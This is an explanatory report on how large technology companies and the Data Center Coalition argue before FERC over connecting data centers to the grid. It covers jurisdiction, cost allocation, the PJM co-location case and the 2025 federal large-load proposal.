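# How Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Data Center Coalition argue their case before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission

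## Who speaks for data centers at FERC, and what FERC can decide

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the US agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission and the wholesale markets where power plants sell their output. Its five commissioners oversee six of the country's seven grid operators, the regional bodies that run high-voltage networks and power markets for many utilities. The seventh runs most of the Texas grid, which lies outside FERC's authority. PJM, the largest grid operator, serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Since 2024 FERC has been deciding how data centers may connect to this system, what they must pay, and when a grid operator may cut their power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and their trade group, the Data Center Coalition (DCC), have all tried to influence these decisions.

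Data centers used about 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US consumption. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt 2026), a Congressional Research Service primer, cites a Department of Energy study that projects a share of 9.5 to 15.3 percent in 2030. Regulators call such customers large loads, where "load" means electricity demand. The Energy Secretary's 2025 proposal to FERC defined a large load as one of more than 20 megawatts, roughly the demand of 16,500 homes according to *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Many new data centers are at least ten times that size.

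### The coalition and the four companies

The Data Center Coalition (DCC) calls itself the "voice of the U.S. data center industry" in *Data Centers as Large Loads* (2025), a slide deck it presented to PJM. Its members own and operate data centers or lease large amounts of space in them. Reuters has named Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the owners the DCC represents, and *Data Center Providers, Cloud MSPs Push U.S. Treasury* (Panettieri, 2025) lists Meta as well. Josh Levi, the DCC's president, speaks for it before Congress. The DCC gave FERC two contacts for its energy filings: Aaron Tinjum, its vice president for energy, and Morgan Johnson, its senior energy policy manager (Data Center Coalition, 2025).

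It is less clear how far the DCC speaks for any one company. Its filings "do not necessarily reflect the views of each individual DCC member", according to a footnote in comments to PJM that it wrote jointly with the VA SCC, Virginia's utility regulator (VA SCC and Data Center Coalition, 2026). Its members include landlords, tenants and companies that build for themselves, so a DCC position is probably best read as one they could all accept. The large companies also file on their own. *Big tech and utilities push FERC for power plant policy* (Camacho, 2024) reported that Google and Amazon did so in December 2024, along with 35 other parties. A company's own filing, where there is one, is better evidence of what it wants than the DCC's.

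All four companies come to FERC as buyers of power, and data centers get it in three main ways. Most take service from the local utility like any other customer. Some contract with a particular power plant, which delivers its output to the grid, and the data center draws from the grid in a separate transaction. Others build or buy a plant that feeds the data center directly.

Amazon has a direct stake in co-location, in which a large load connects on the power plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid. It plans data centers beside Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a project that ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules* shows as an example of the arrangement. Google and Meta buy very large amounts of power by contract. *A Pledge for Power*, from CEBA, an association of corporate energy customers, credits Google with adding more than 22 gigawatts of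 clean energy to grids worldwide over a decade, and Meta with supporting nearly 28. Plants that deliver to the grid need a connection and room on the lines, so FERC's transmission rules also affect the value of those contracts. Microsoft started what it calls a Community-First AI Infrastructure initiative in 2026. All four companies signed the White House's "ratepayer protection pledge", which *How Big Tech learned to speak FERC* (Tamborrino and Kirkland, 2026) describes as a voluntary promise to pay for the grid upgrades and electricity their data centers need.

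### Where federal authority stops

The division of power between FERC and the states began with a gap in the law. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not regulate the price a plant in the state charged a Massachusetts company for electricity. No federal agency could regulate it either. Congress closed the gap in 1935 with the Federal Power Act, which gave a federal commission authority over the interstate business and left the rest to the states.

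Section 201 of the Act (*Declaration of policy; application of subchapter* in the U.S. Code) gives FERC authority over the transmission of electricity in interstate commerce and its sale at wholesale, defined as a sale "to any person for resale". The section excludes "any other sale" and, with some exceptions, power plants and local distribution lines. A data center uses the electricity it buys, so its purchase is a retail sale regulated by the state, however large the data center is.

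The Act does not expressly mention the physical connection of customers to the grid, which states have long handled. In its *Initial Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* (2025), NARUC, the state regulators' association, argued that FERC had never tried to assert jurisdiction over these connections because the statute gave it none. NARUC added that section 212(h) bars FERC from ordering transmission service directly to an end user. It also argued that state commissions set rates by balancing households, shops and factories against one another, and cannot do that properly if a federal agency removes one group of customers from the balance.

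The argument for federal jurisdiction is based on FERC's authority over interstate transmission. FERC has set the terms on which power plants connect to the interstate grid since 2003, and a data center of several hundred megawatts can affect reliability and wholesale costs about as much as a power plant does. The dispute is over whether connecting such a data center to a high-voltage line is more like connecting a new power plant, which falls under federal jurisdiction, or a new factory, which does not. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said in March 2026 that federal jurisdiction was very clear, according to RTO Insider's *Swett Affirms FERC’s Jurisdiction in Connecting Large Loads* (2026).

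Three months later FERC made a narrower claim. In six orders to the grid operators, it asserted exclusive authority over the rates and terms of transmission service for large loads, the studies that determine what new equipment the service requires, and the cost of that equipment. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the orders concern service to an "eligible customer" acting on a large load's behalf. That customer is typically the utility that supplies the data center, so FERC mostly regulates data centers indirectly. The states keep authority over the terms of retail sales, who may make them, and the siting and construction of the project. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) notes that FERC declined to rule on its authority over other aspects of adding large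 loads.

In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail, or temporarily cut, large loads that lacked matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

FERC's decisions still affect retail bills, because utilities generally pass on the transmission rates it sets. In its summary of the June orders, FERC said it would guard against cost shifting among transmission customers and left states to prevent it among retail customers. A household can therefore be well protected at one level and poorly protected at the other. The DCC works at both levels. In joint comments, it and Virginia's regulator announced a project to draft model retail tariffs for other states.

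### How a case moves

A utility's or grid operator's rates, terms and conditions are set out in a tariff, which FERC must approve. Utilities initiate most changes by filing new tariff language under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, normally at least 60 days before the change takes effect. They must show that the change is just and reasonable. Opponents can file a protest asking FERC to reject the change or attach conditions, but they cannot expect FERC to substitute a rival design merely because it is better. If the commissioners split two to two, the law treats their failure to act as an order accepting the change, which opponents can then challenge.

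Section 206 applies to tariffs already in force. Anyone, including a data center company, may file a complaint. FERC can also open a case itself, often with a show cause order, which requires the grid operator to defend its existing rules or propose changes. Under the U.S. Code, FERC or the complainant bears the burden of proving that the existing terms are unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory before FERC can set new ones. FERC can order refunds, but only back to a date it sets near the start of the case. Comments carry more weight than under section 205 because FERC has to settle on new terms and can take them from anyone's filing.

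The June 2026 orders used this second route. McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders* (2026) sets out the timetable: 21 days to join the case, 60 days for the grid operators to answer, 30 more for others to comment, and a possible pause of up to 90 days. FERC also urged the grid operators to file their own section 205 changes rather than wait for FERC to impose changes. The grid operators therefore write the first draft, and data center companies argue for changes to it. Grid operators had filed their reforms by mid-November, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

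A rule, unlike a tariff order, can bind utilities across the country. FERC normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and then issues a final one. It may first issue an advance notice, which it describes as a "pre-proposal" used to ask questions. The Energy Secretary's 2025 proposal was an advance notice. Comments at this stage can change what FERC later proposes, or persuade it to propose nothing, but they produce no enforceable terms and nothing that can be appealed.

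Anyone can comment, and every comment joins the official record, but commenting in a tariff case does not make a company a party. To become one, the company must intervene, which requires a separate filing with its own deadline. FERC's *How to File a Rehearing Request* explains that intervenors have 30 days after a final order to ask the commission to reconsider, and that they waive any issue they fail to list. After rehearing, they can go to a federal court of appeals. The court reviews whether FERC stayed within the statute and gave adequate reasons, but does not redesign the tariff. A well-argued comment can matter at this stage because FERC is more vulnerable in court if it ignored a serious objection in its own record.

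### What an upgrade costs, and whom

Most of the money in these cases depends on three terms. Network upgrades are the new or enlarged lines, transformers and other equipment that the grid needs to serve a new user or power plant reliably. Network service is the standard firm transmission service for a customer's whole load. A utility usually buys it for everyone it supplies. The utility then pays part of the yearly costs of the transmission owner (the company that owns the lines), in proportion to its share of peak demand. Cost causation is the rule that charges should reflect the costs a customer causes and the benefits it receives.

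Suppose a transmission owner needs $1 billion a year for its existing lines, and its customers' combined peak is 9,800 megawatts. Connecting a new 200-megawatt data center requires a $100 million upgrade, which adds $12 million a year in financing and upkeep. The combined peak rises to 10,000 megawatts, and the data center accounts for 2 percent of it.

| | Data center pays each year | Other customers pay each year |
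|---|---|---|
| Before the data center connects | nothing | $1,000 million |
| Data center pays for the upgrade, plus its share of the old grid | $32 million | $980 million |
| All customers share the upgrade | $20.24 million | $991.76 million |

Other customers pay less than before in both cases, because the data center helps pay for existing lines. Sharing the cost of the upgrade reduces their saving by $11.76 million. If the upgrade cost $500 million, or $60 million a year, sharing it would leave them paying $1,038.8 million, more than before the data center came. They would also pay for the whole upgrade if the owner built it and the data center never opened. That risk is real. Lawson and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50 to 60 percent of the data center capacity due within one to two years will come online on time.

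Both sides can invoke cost causation, so it does not settle which row of the table is right. Supporters of charging the data center say it should pay because it triggered the upgrade. The Data Center Coalition also appealed to cost causation in its 2025 comments, but wanted the cost to go to "the parties that benefit", which may include everyone who uses the upgraded line. CSIS describes a compromise that state commissions, utilities and technology firms put forward, in which a large load, such as a data center, pays upfront and gets some of the money back if the upgrade later proves useful to the whole system.

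Regions also need resource adequacy, which means enough generating capacity to meet expected peak demand with a reserve. A transmission line does not provide that capacity, even when it is fully paid for. Research summarized by Lawson and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the states with the largest growth in data center demand generally saw electricity prices fall, perhaps because utilities could spread fixed costs over more sales. That is weak reassurance for a region short of power plants. Lawson and colleagues count data center demand among several likely causes of price increases in PJM in 2025 and 2026.

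### "They don't speak FERC"

On March 26, 2026, at the CERAWeek energy conference in Houston, Swett complained about how the largest data center companies, often called hyperscalers, deal with FERC. According to Argus Media's *FERC laments disconnect between hyperscalers, grid* (2026), she heard "nine times as much" from traditional utilities, and when the technology companies did come in, many of them "don't speak FERC". She said their complaints about utilities showed a poor grasp of how utilities and the grid work. She also put some of the blame on FERC's own processes, which she called "a morass and a black box" to a normal person, and said utilities could do more to explain themselves.

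The remark should be read somewhat cautiously, because Swett was talking about direct conversation and fluency, and her ratio was an impression she gave at a conference. The commission already knew the companies. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech’s Growing Clean Energy Thirst Shaping Power Grid Policy* (2022) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were hiring energy experts and pressing regulators more than three years before she spoke. At that time they mainly wanted policies that would help them buy clean power faster.

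Tamborrino and Kirkland report that AI developers pushed for two months to get face-to-face meetings at FERC before its June decision. Google had started sooner, hiring energy and regulatory specialists and outside counsel after President Trump returned to office in 2025. An Nvidia policy director, however, said in April that he did not think the chipmaker had ever filed comments at FERC. One AI executive, speaking anonymously, thought the commission also had things to learn, because it had dealt with the same kinds of company for a century.

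By June, nine Midwestern utilities had asked FERC to suspend competitive bidding for five years on transmission projects linked to data centers, citing the AI industry's hurry. Kirkland (2026) reported in *AI industry rejects utility effort to restrict competition* that Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the request. Tech companies told FERC that faster construction would not make up for losing the savings from competitive bidding.

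## The PJM case on data centers built beside power plants

### Amazon and the Susquehanna plant

In March 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus next to Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant. Talen planned to supply it with up to 960 megawatts directly from the plant, without using PJM's transmission lines. The plant's connection agreement already allowed it to supply up to 300 megawatts this way. In June 2024 PJM filed with FERC an amended agreement that raised the limit to 480 megawatts and covered the equipment that would keep the data center from drawing on the grid if the plant shut down. The amendment needed FERC's approval because its terms departed from PJM's standard agreement.

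Two utility companies, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected that the data center would pay nothing toward the transmission system. They estimated that other customers would pay up to $140 million more a year as a result. Talen argued that the data center had no right to grid power, even as backup, and should not pay for a service it did not use.

FERC rejected the agreement in a 2-1 vote on November 1, 2024. Commissioners Mark Christie and Lindsay See found that PJM had not shown why this plant needed special terms. PJM had relied on a guidance document that covered co-location in general, which raised the question of whether it meant to offer the same terms to every similar plant. The decision did not settle the dispute over costs. Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, dissented. He thought PJM had addressed the reliability concerns and called the rejection a step backward for reliability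 and national security.

FERC upheld its decision in April 2025. Two months later Talen and Amazon announced a larger, 1,920-megawatt deal and a move to a "front-of-the-meter" arrangement, in which Talen sells the power but the local utility delivers it over the grid. PJM's transmission owners cited the move as evidence that existing services were good enough, according to FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding*, the December 2025 decision in the wider PJM case. The move is fair evidence for a site like Susquehanna, where a large nuclear plant already has large transmission lines, but weaker evidence for places where new lines would take years to build.

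### The coalition's case and the replies to it

FERC held a conference on co-location the same day it rejected the Susquehanna agreement. Aaron Tinjum presented six principles there on behalf of the Data Center Coalition. As the coalition later restated them, large customers should be free to connect on a power plant's side of the meter, their projects should undergo studies of their effect on the grid, and regulators should accept co-location as a practical response to long waits for power. Google and Amazon sent FERC their own comments that December. In February 2025, FERC issued a show cause order to PJM and its transmission owners over how PJM's tariff treats co-location. It combined this case with a complaint from Constellation, a nuclear plant owner that wanted clear rules for serving data centers directly.

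Google was the only one of the four companies on FERC's list of participants in the case. It joined through Google LLC and Google Energy LLC, and FERC recorded no comments from either. Amazon did not join, although its project had done much to start the dispute, but Talen, whose interests overlapped with Amazon's, took part. Of the five organizations, only the DCC filed comments in answer to the show cause order, on April 23, 2025.

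The Data Center Coalition argued that poor planning had led to co-location, not the other way around. It said companies were building beside power plants because new generators and large customers faced long delays in connecting to the grid. If PJM had plenty of power, the coalition said, regulators would probably see co-location as useful. FERC accepted part of this argument, agreeing that growing demand strains supply wherever a new customer connects.

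Opponents were more worried about how fast the region could lose supply. Consumer advocates for Maryland and New Jersey said this could happen faster if existing plants switched to co-located customers than if data centers connected to the grid in the ordinary way. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative compared co-location to a lifeboat for some customers that leaves everyone else worse off. Both objections are strongest for existing plants, because a data center built with a new plant adds supply as well as demand.

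The sharpest disagreement was over whether every co-located data center should count as network load and therefore have to take network service. PJM's transmission owners argued that it should, because a data center synchronized with the grid relies on it at every moment, even if protective equipment stops the data center from drawing grid power when its power plant fails. The DCC called this approach "overbroad and unworkable". It wanted PJM to consider how much each project relied on the grid, which services it took and how its meters were arranged.

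Each side estimated the costs that the other side's approach would shift to ordinary customers. FERC reported the transmission owners' estimate that a 480-megawatt data center in the Chicago area could avoid about $121 million a year by staying outside network service. A typical household would then pay about $25.57 more a year than if the data center paid its full share. This does not show that bills would rise above what households would pay if nobody built the data center. Constellation estimated that connecting a 1,000-megawatt load would cost about $126 million, which all transmission customers would share if every data center had to take network service. The two estimates are not directly comparable because Constellation counted construction costs, while the transmission owners counted lost yearly payments.

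PJM's independent market monitor, which watches its markets for abuse, said co-location let large loads avoid charges for services that keep the grid stable. It opposed any special treatment for them in the capacity market, where PJM pays power plants to be available. But it supported faster connections for data centers that bring new generation, if the data center connects directly to the grid and the new plant sells its capacity to PJM.

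The DCC wanted the parties that benefit from upgrades to pay for them. Environmental groups answered that utilities were already spreading the cost of local projects for data centers across all their customers, and that many early projects had no wider benefit. If the groups were right, the DCC's rule would often require the data center to pay the full cost.

The Data Center Coalition also asked FERC to change how PJM forecasts demand. PJM adds utilities' reports of large new customers to its own forecast, and the coalition said those reports used inconsistent assumptions that nobody checked in a standard way. For any addition of 50 megawatts or more, it wanted the utility to show that the project was commercially ready, for example with a signed service agreement, control of the site or progress on permits. It also wanted PJM to publish its assumptions and compare past forecasts with what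 happened. Under the proposal, utilities would disclose which local transmission projects they were building mainly for large loads, and PJM would confirm whether its forecast already included those loads.

Some of the DCC's opponents supported these proposals. Environmental groups also wanted PJM to count only data centers with firm commitments, because an inflated forecast can lead to unnecessary power lines and higher capacity prices. The DCC's members had a commercial reason to agree, since they pay those prices too. The DCC was less clear about how strict the test should be. In one passage it asked for milestones flexible enough to include genuine projects at an earlier stage, and in another it said PJM should count only projects with "stringent financial commitments". A company with a site and permits but no large deposit might meet the first standard but not the second.

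Finally, the DCC asked FERC to pause the case for 90 days of settlement talks under a judge. Constellation and other power plant owners had made the same request.

### What FERC ordered in December 2025

On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it had no clear rules for co-location and no service designed for data centers able to limit how much power they take from the grid. Under the new rules, a plant that serves a co-located data center must name an eligible customer to take transmission service on the data center's behalf, unless both the plant and the data center are disconnected from the grid.

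The eligible customer can still choose network service and pay for the data center's whole demand. If the grid needs upgrades first, the customer can take a new interim service until they are finished. PJM can interrupt this service before it cuts service to firm customers. The customer pays the full network rate but no capacity charge, because PJM does not buy capacity for a load it can interrupt.

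The other new options are permanent. Firm contract demand service gives the data center a guaranteed amount of grid power, and PJM plans transmission and buys capacity for that amount only. Non-firm contract demand service lets the data center reserve spare transmission for periods from an hour to a month, with no capacity charge. PJM cuts non-firm service first in an emergency. A customer can combine the two, but pays a penalty if it takes more than it arranged. Under every option, the customer also pays for regulation, which balances supply and demand from moment to moment, and for black start, which restores the grid after a blackout. Both charges are based on the data center's full demand.

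FERC set stricter rules for existing plants than for new ones. An existing plant cannot divert its output to a data center until the grid has every upgrade needed to stay reliable without that output, and the plant's owner must pay for them all. The owner of a new plant can ask to connect it at less than its full capacity, since some of its power will never reach the grid. The plant may then need fewer grid upgrades and be able to start sooner.

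FERC also restricted netting, a 2004 rule that let a customer with its own generator subtract the generator's output from its demand before PJM calculated its transmission charges. PJM said it had designed the rule for much smaller loads, such as a warehouse with solar panels. A large data center could use it to reduce those charges to zero and still rely on the grid whenever its generator failed. FERC told PJM to propose a size limit for netting. Existing users could continue for three years, or until the end of a contract they had signed for this purpose.

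The DCC did best on its requests about service and worst on those about procedure and forecasting:

| What the DCC asked for | What FERC decided |
|---|---|
| Clear tariff rules that allow several kinds of co-location | Granted, though states still decide who may sell power to a data center |
| No automatic classification as network load | Granted, but every co-located load on the grid needs some form of transmission service |
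| Upgrade costs for the parties that benefit | Existing plants pay for all upgrades needed to replace their output |
| A 90-day pause for settlement talks | Denied |
| Proof of readiness for forecast additions of 50 MW or more | Not ordered; PJM had to report on its forecasting plans within 30 days |
| Disclosure of local transmission projects for large loads | Not ordered |

State law limits what the DCC gained. Commissioner Judy Chang noted that the new services might be useful in only a few states, because many require customers to buy from the local utility. The Northern Virginia cooperative said a plant could not sell directly to a data center in Virginia unless state law authorized it to supply customers in that area.

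### A 300-megawatt data center beside a 200-megawatt plant

Suppose a 300-megawatt data center uses all the output of an existing 200-megawatt plant. With network service, PJM plans for the full 300 megawatts. With contract demand service, the data center can buy 100 megawatts of firm service and rely on the plant for the rest.

The table uses the transmission rate from the earlier example, $100,000 per megawatt a year, and assumes capacity costs $120,000. It also assumes that firm contract demand service costs as much per megawatt as network service, a question FERC left open. It leaves out regulation and black start, which cost the same either way.

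| Per year | Network service | Contract demand service |
|---|---|---|
| Firm grid service | 300 MW | 100 MW |
| Data center's transmission charge | $30 million | $10 million |
| Data center's capacity charge | $36 million | $12 million |
| Plant's income from selling capacity | $24 million | none |
| Net cost to the two together | $42 million | $22 million |

The data center saves $24 million on capacity, but the plant loses about the same amount, because an existing plant cannot sell PJM the capacity it has dedicated to a contract demand customer. In practice the plant would lose somewhat less, since PJM does not credit plants with their full output. The net gain is the $20 million saved on transmission. Whether that is fair to other customers depends on how much transmission spending PJM avoids by planning for 100 megawatts instead of 300.

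The data center also takes on more risk. If the plant fails, a network customer can draw all 300 megawatts from the grid. A contract demand customer must stay within 100 megawatts unless it has reserved non-firm service for the other 200 and the grid has spare capacity. Under the old netting rule, the data center could have paid for 100 megawatts and still drawn 300.

If the plant could supply all 300 megawatts, the savings would be harder to defend, because the data center could reserve no transmission and pay only for regulation and black start. Chang thought this was too little and called for a minimum charge. According to figures she cited in FERC's order, the two services cost an average of $206.5 million across PJM over the first nine months of 2024 and 2025, about 2 percent of the $10.81 billion cost of transmission. At that ratio, the data center in the example would pay roughly $600,000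 a year instead of $30 million.

Constellation had argued that a data center should not pay for transmission if its equipment prevents it from taking grid power. Chang answered that the plant could not operate as planned without the grid, even if the data center never drew power from it. This argument is especially persuasive for nuclear plants, which PJM said cannot run as isolated systems. It supports some charge but does not establish how large the charge should be. Chang thought it should cover at least a share of the cost of operating and maintaining the grid, and asked whether it should also cover some of the investment in new equipment. FERC put the question to the parties, along with the rates and detailed terms of the new services.

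### PJM's terms for the new services

PJM proposed its terms in February 2026. It wanted some form of service to cover every megawatt of a data center's demand, so that its engineers could study what would happen if the plant or the protective equipment failed. In the example, the data center would need firm service for 100 megawatts and non-firm service for the 200 megawatts that the plant normally supplies. The non-firm service would be available only when the plant was offline or running below its normal output.

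Developers and clean energy groups objected that this was too narrow, because they wanted to use non-firm service whenever the grid had room. PJM replied that this would turn a backup service into a permanent version of the interim service, and that the grid could not safely support it. The wording of the December order favors the developers. FERC said non-firm service "must be available during normal operations", and it mentioned a plant outage only as an example of when a customer might want it. It also said customers could use non-firm service to take more than their firm amount. PJM's reliability concerns may still justify a limit, but the order does not appear to include this one.

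PJM also wanted to stop data centers on the interim service from using the power plant beside them once it had told them to cut their demand. In December, Commissioner David Rosner had described nearly the opposite, saying that a data center waiting for full service could keep running on power from a new plant beside it. FERC's order allowed this only if PJM's tariff permitted it, so PJM could refuse. The restriction could determine whether a data center runs normally through a shortage or has to shut down or switch to backup generators.

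PJM considered financial penalties insufficient for loads this large. A customer would lose access to contract demand service the first time it failed to cut its demand when told to. If its protective equipment malfunctioned, PJM would suspend the service the first time and end it the second. The customer could then move to network service and pay for its full demand.

PJM asked to start all three services on June 1, 2029, although it would accept and study applications as soon as FERC had set the terms. It normally buys capacity three years ahead, so it needed time to buy enough for customers with firm contract demand service. The interim and non-firm services involve no capacity purchases, but PJM wanted the same date for them. The delay would matter most for the interim service, which FERC had created to get data centers running before their grid upgrades were ready.

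## The 2025 federal proposal on connecting large loads

On October 23, 2025, while the PJM case was still open, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC for national rules on connecting large loads, with or without a power plant beside them. He acted under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, a seldom-used power to propose rules to the commission. He wanted a final decision by April 30, 2026. FERC invited comments on the proposal in docket RM26-4.

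### What the proposal asked for

The National Law Review lists several of the DOE proposal's 14 principles. Federal procedures would apply to loads of more than 20 megawatts connecting to the transmission system. Grid operators and utilities would study these loads together with new power plants and require standard deposits, proof of readiness and penalties for withdrawing.

A new load would pay for all the network upgrades that the studies assigned to it, although Wright asked whether it should later get some of the money back through credits. Loads that agreed to curtailment would get faster studies, perhaps completed in 60 days. "Hybrid" facilities, in which a large load shares a connection point with a power plant, would also get them if they agreed to curtailment and let the grid operator direct the plant's output.

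### How the companies answered

FERC received between 150 and 200 comments around the first deadline, November 21, and replies followed on December 5. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which it later sent to PJM, cites the companies' filings by page. NASUCA's *Reply Comments of the National Association of State Utility Consumer Advocates* (2025) quotes Microsoft and Amazon directly. Latitude Media and Utility Dive reported on the other main points. A dash means that these sources don't give a company's position on that question.

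| | Jurisdiction | Upgrade costs | Speed | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCC | A "measured approach" that respects state roles, with a more uniform process | — | Study new loads and plants together; do not restudy advanced projects | — |
| Amazon | A clear process that respects jurisdictional boundaries | — | Discourage speculative requests that delay others | — |
| Google | National rules for connecting plants near large loads | Charges based on the right to draw power; long contracts and minimum payments | 90-day studies for paired plants and loads | Count only the pair's net use of the grid |
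| Microsoft | Standard study requirements | Pay upfront, with repayment over time | Study new loads and plants together | Recognize that flexible loads may need fewer upgrades |
| Meta | No uniform national rule; guidance and possibly minimum standards, starting at 75 MW | — | Faster studies for loads paired with new plants | Do not reserve fast studies for loads that accept curtailment |

CSIS described technology companies as supporters of a stronger federal role, which fits OpenAI better than the DCC, Amazon or Meta. OpenAI wanted FERC to put projects above 250 megawatts on a mandatory fast track in the national interest. The DCC complained that a patchwork of rules was delaying investment, but it also wanted existing agreements to continue on their own terms. Meta warned that a detailed national rule could slow connections by ignoring regional differences.

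Their caution makes commercial sense because a company that has spent years negotiating with a utility under state rules could lose time if FERC replaced the process. Google's request for national rules was less legally risky than it might seem, because it concerned power plants near data centers, and FERC already regulates how plants connect to the interstate grid.

Microsoft's offer on costs was a version of the compromise CSIS had described. Utilities had a different reason to oppose charging data centers directly for upgrades. A utility earns a regulated return on equipment it finances itself and generally earns nothing on equipment a customer has paid for. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, wanted large loads to pay for their use of the transmission system instead. That would spare data centers the large upfront bill in Wright's proposal.

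The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative (Harvard ELI, 2026) warned that this approach would leave other customers subsidizing data centers at first. It cited a model in which a data center paying only the standard network rate would take about fifteen years to pay as much as it would if charged directly for its upgrades. In the model, the upgrades cost $1.16 million per megawatt, or $580 million for a 500-megawatt data center. At the rate of $100,000 per megawatt in the earlier examples, that data center would pay $50 million a year and take almost 12 years to cover the construction cost, even if it paid no financing costs and contributed nothing to the existing grid. Google's offer of long contracts would therefore protect other customers much better if the contracts ran for fifteen years rather than five.

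The companies also disagreed about curtailment. Microsoft supported the idea that flexible data centers could reduce the need for upgrades. Meta said many data centers could tolerate little downtime and that their backup generators often faced strict rules outside emergencies. PJM's market monitor went further and called voluntary curtailment by data centers "regulatory fiction". CSIS cites Duke University research showing that curtailment during a few critical hours could reduce strain on the grid and the need for generating capacity. The research does not show how many data center owners would agree to it.

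### Net or gross demand

Google argued that planners should treat a data center and a power plant at the same connection point as one unit. If the data center uses 500 megawatts and the plant produces 500, no power flows between the pair and the rest of the grid. Google concluded that planners should study the pair within 90 days. It wanted similar treatment for "electrically proximate" pairs, which are close enough on the network to affect the wider grid almost as if they were at one site. Google also asked the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest, to study co-located plants and loads based on their "net impact on the grid".

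The calculation is correct when everything runs as planned, but planners also have to consider what happens when something fails:

| Situation | Plant produces | Data center uses | Flow to or from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run normally | 500 MW | 500 MW | None |
| Plant fails and data center keeps running | 0 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW from the grid |
| Data center shuts down and plant keeps running | 500 MW | 0 MW | 500 MW into the grid |
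| Plant fails and equipment disconnects the data center | 0 MW | 0 MW | None |

PJM's transmission owners wanted separate studies of the data center and the plant because, if either shut down, the grid might have to accommodate the other in full. Utilities also argued, as they had in the PJM case, that a data center drawing no net power from the grid still relies on it. Latitude Media's *A Google-backed blueprint for FERC’s data center fast lane* reports a similar objection to a study that Google sponsored, which is that losing a large plant or load can redirect power across PJM and require upgrades elsewhere.

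Levitt (2025), in *Affidavit of Andrew Levitt, et al*, made a stronger version of the net-flow argument on behalf of Eolian, an energy developer. The proposal would simplify studies for a site that can stop exchanging power with the grid whenever the grid operator tells it to. If the plant cannot run, the data center must cut its demand. This would make the second situation in the table much less likely, provided the equipment works, but the data center would have to accept interruptions that Meta said many data centers could not tolerate. An owner that wants uninterrupted power from the grid cannot reasonably ask planners to ignore its full demand.

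Even when the power plant and the data center are both running, the plant's output has to match the data center's demand from moment to moment. FERC Commissioner David Rosner noted that some large loads can change their consumption within seconds. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator in the central United States, limits such changes to 20 megawatts a minute unless it directs otherwise. At that rate, a 500-megawatt data center would take 25 minutes to go from zero to full demand. If the plant and the data center are at different substations, the lines between them may have to carry the full 500 megawatts even when no power flows beyond those substations.

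### State regulators, consumer advocates and Congress

State regulators, like Meta, opposed a uniform federal process, but they were more concerned with protecting other customers than with connecting data centers quickly. Their association, NARUC, offered to look for solutions that would avoid a fight over jurisdiction, and asked FERC to bring federal and state regulators together to examine the problem. In 2026 it pointed to work already under way in the states. Virginia's regulator, for example, had required the utility Dominion to file its procedures for managing requests from large loads. NARUC also warned that separate federal rules for data centers could raise costs or lead to discriminatory treatment for other customers.

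NASUCA, which represents state consumer advocates, called the DOE proposal an "unprecedented expansion" of FERC's authority, according to Utility Dive. It feared that large loads could bypass the local utility and buy power directly from the wholesale market, even in states that did not let customers choose their supplier. The North Carolina regulator's public staff, which advocates for consumers, said that a federal rule could govern a data center's connection but could not give it the right to retail service.

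NASUCA was open to federal minimum standards but asked FERC not to override state tariffs that exceeded them, a position fairly close to Meta's. The Joint Consumer Advocates of Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois also wanted to preserve state authority within a system of federal-state cooperation.

State authority alone would not solve the cost problem, however. Kansas regulators require large loads to make minimum payments toward transmission, which protects the state's retail customers from some of the costs. But the regulators told FERC that existing customers would still have to pay for new lines built in the wider region for data centers that never opened.

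The sharpest conflict with the companies was over repayment. Attorneys general and consumer advocates from ten states argued jointly that data centers should pay for all the upgrades assigned to them. Maine's public advocate argued that credits would defeat the purpose by relieving data centers of part of the cost. Illinois's attorney general also opposed credits. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel would allow an exception if the data center could prove a net public benefit, which is closer to Microsoft's position but puts the burden of proof on the company.

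Many advocates also welcomed curtailment, but on stricter terms than the companies might want. Ohio's advocate would reserve fast studies for loads with enforceable commitments to cut demand, including equipment to verify the cuts and penalties for failing to make them. Illinois's attorney general wanted the equipment and penalties in place before FERC treated curtailment as an option. The joint filing with Pennsylvania and Delaware asked FERC to clarify the rules because data center growth might make cuts necessary. These positions conflict with Meta's request for speed without curtailment.

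Commenters agreed more about speculative projects. Developers often apply to several utilities for what may be one data center, which inflates forecasts and delays other applicants. Amazon, Microsoft and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel all supported stronger requirements to discourage this.

Unlike NARUC, House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) saw a need for quick federal action. They feared a "race to the bottom" in which developers would choose places with the weakest regulations, even if building there imposed higher costs on the grid. They wanted new grid equipment only for data centers certain to be built, and they wanted those data centers to pay the full cost of their connections and upgrades. They also asked for enough transparency to let regulators check that these conditions were met.

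### The June 2026 orders

FERC did not issue a rule by Wright's deadline. On April 16, 2026, it said that further action was warranted, and on June 18 it sent show cause orders to the six grid operators it regulates. Commissioner Judy Chang listed five issues in the orders:

- how grid operators and utilities study service for large loads
- how to keep costs from shifting among transmission customers
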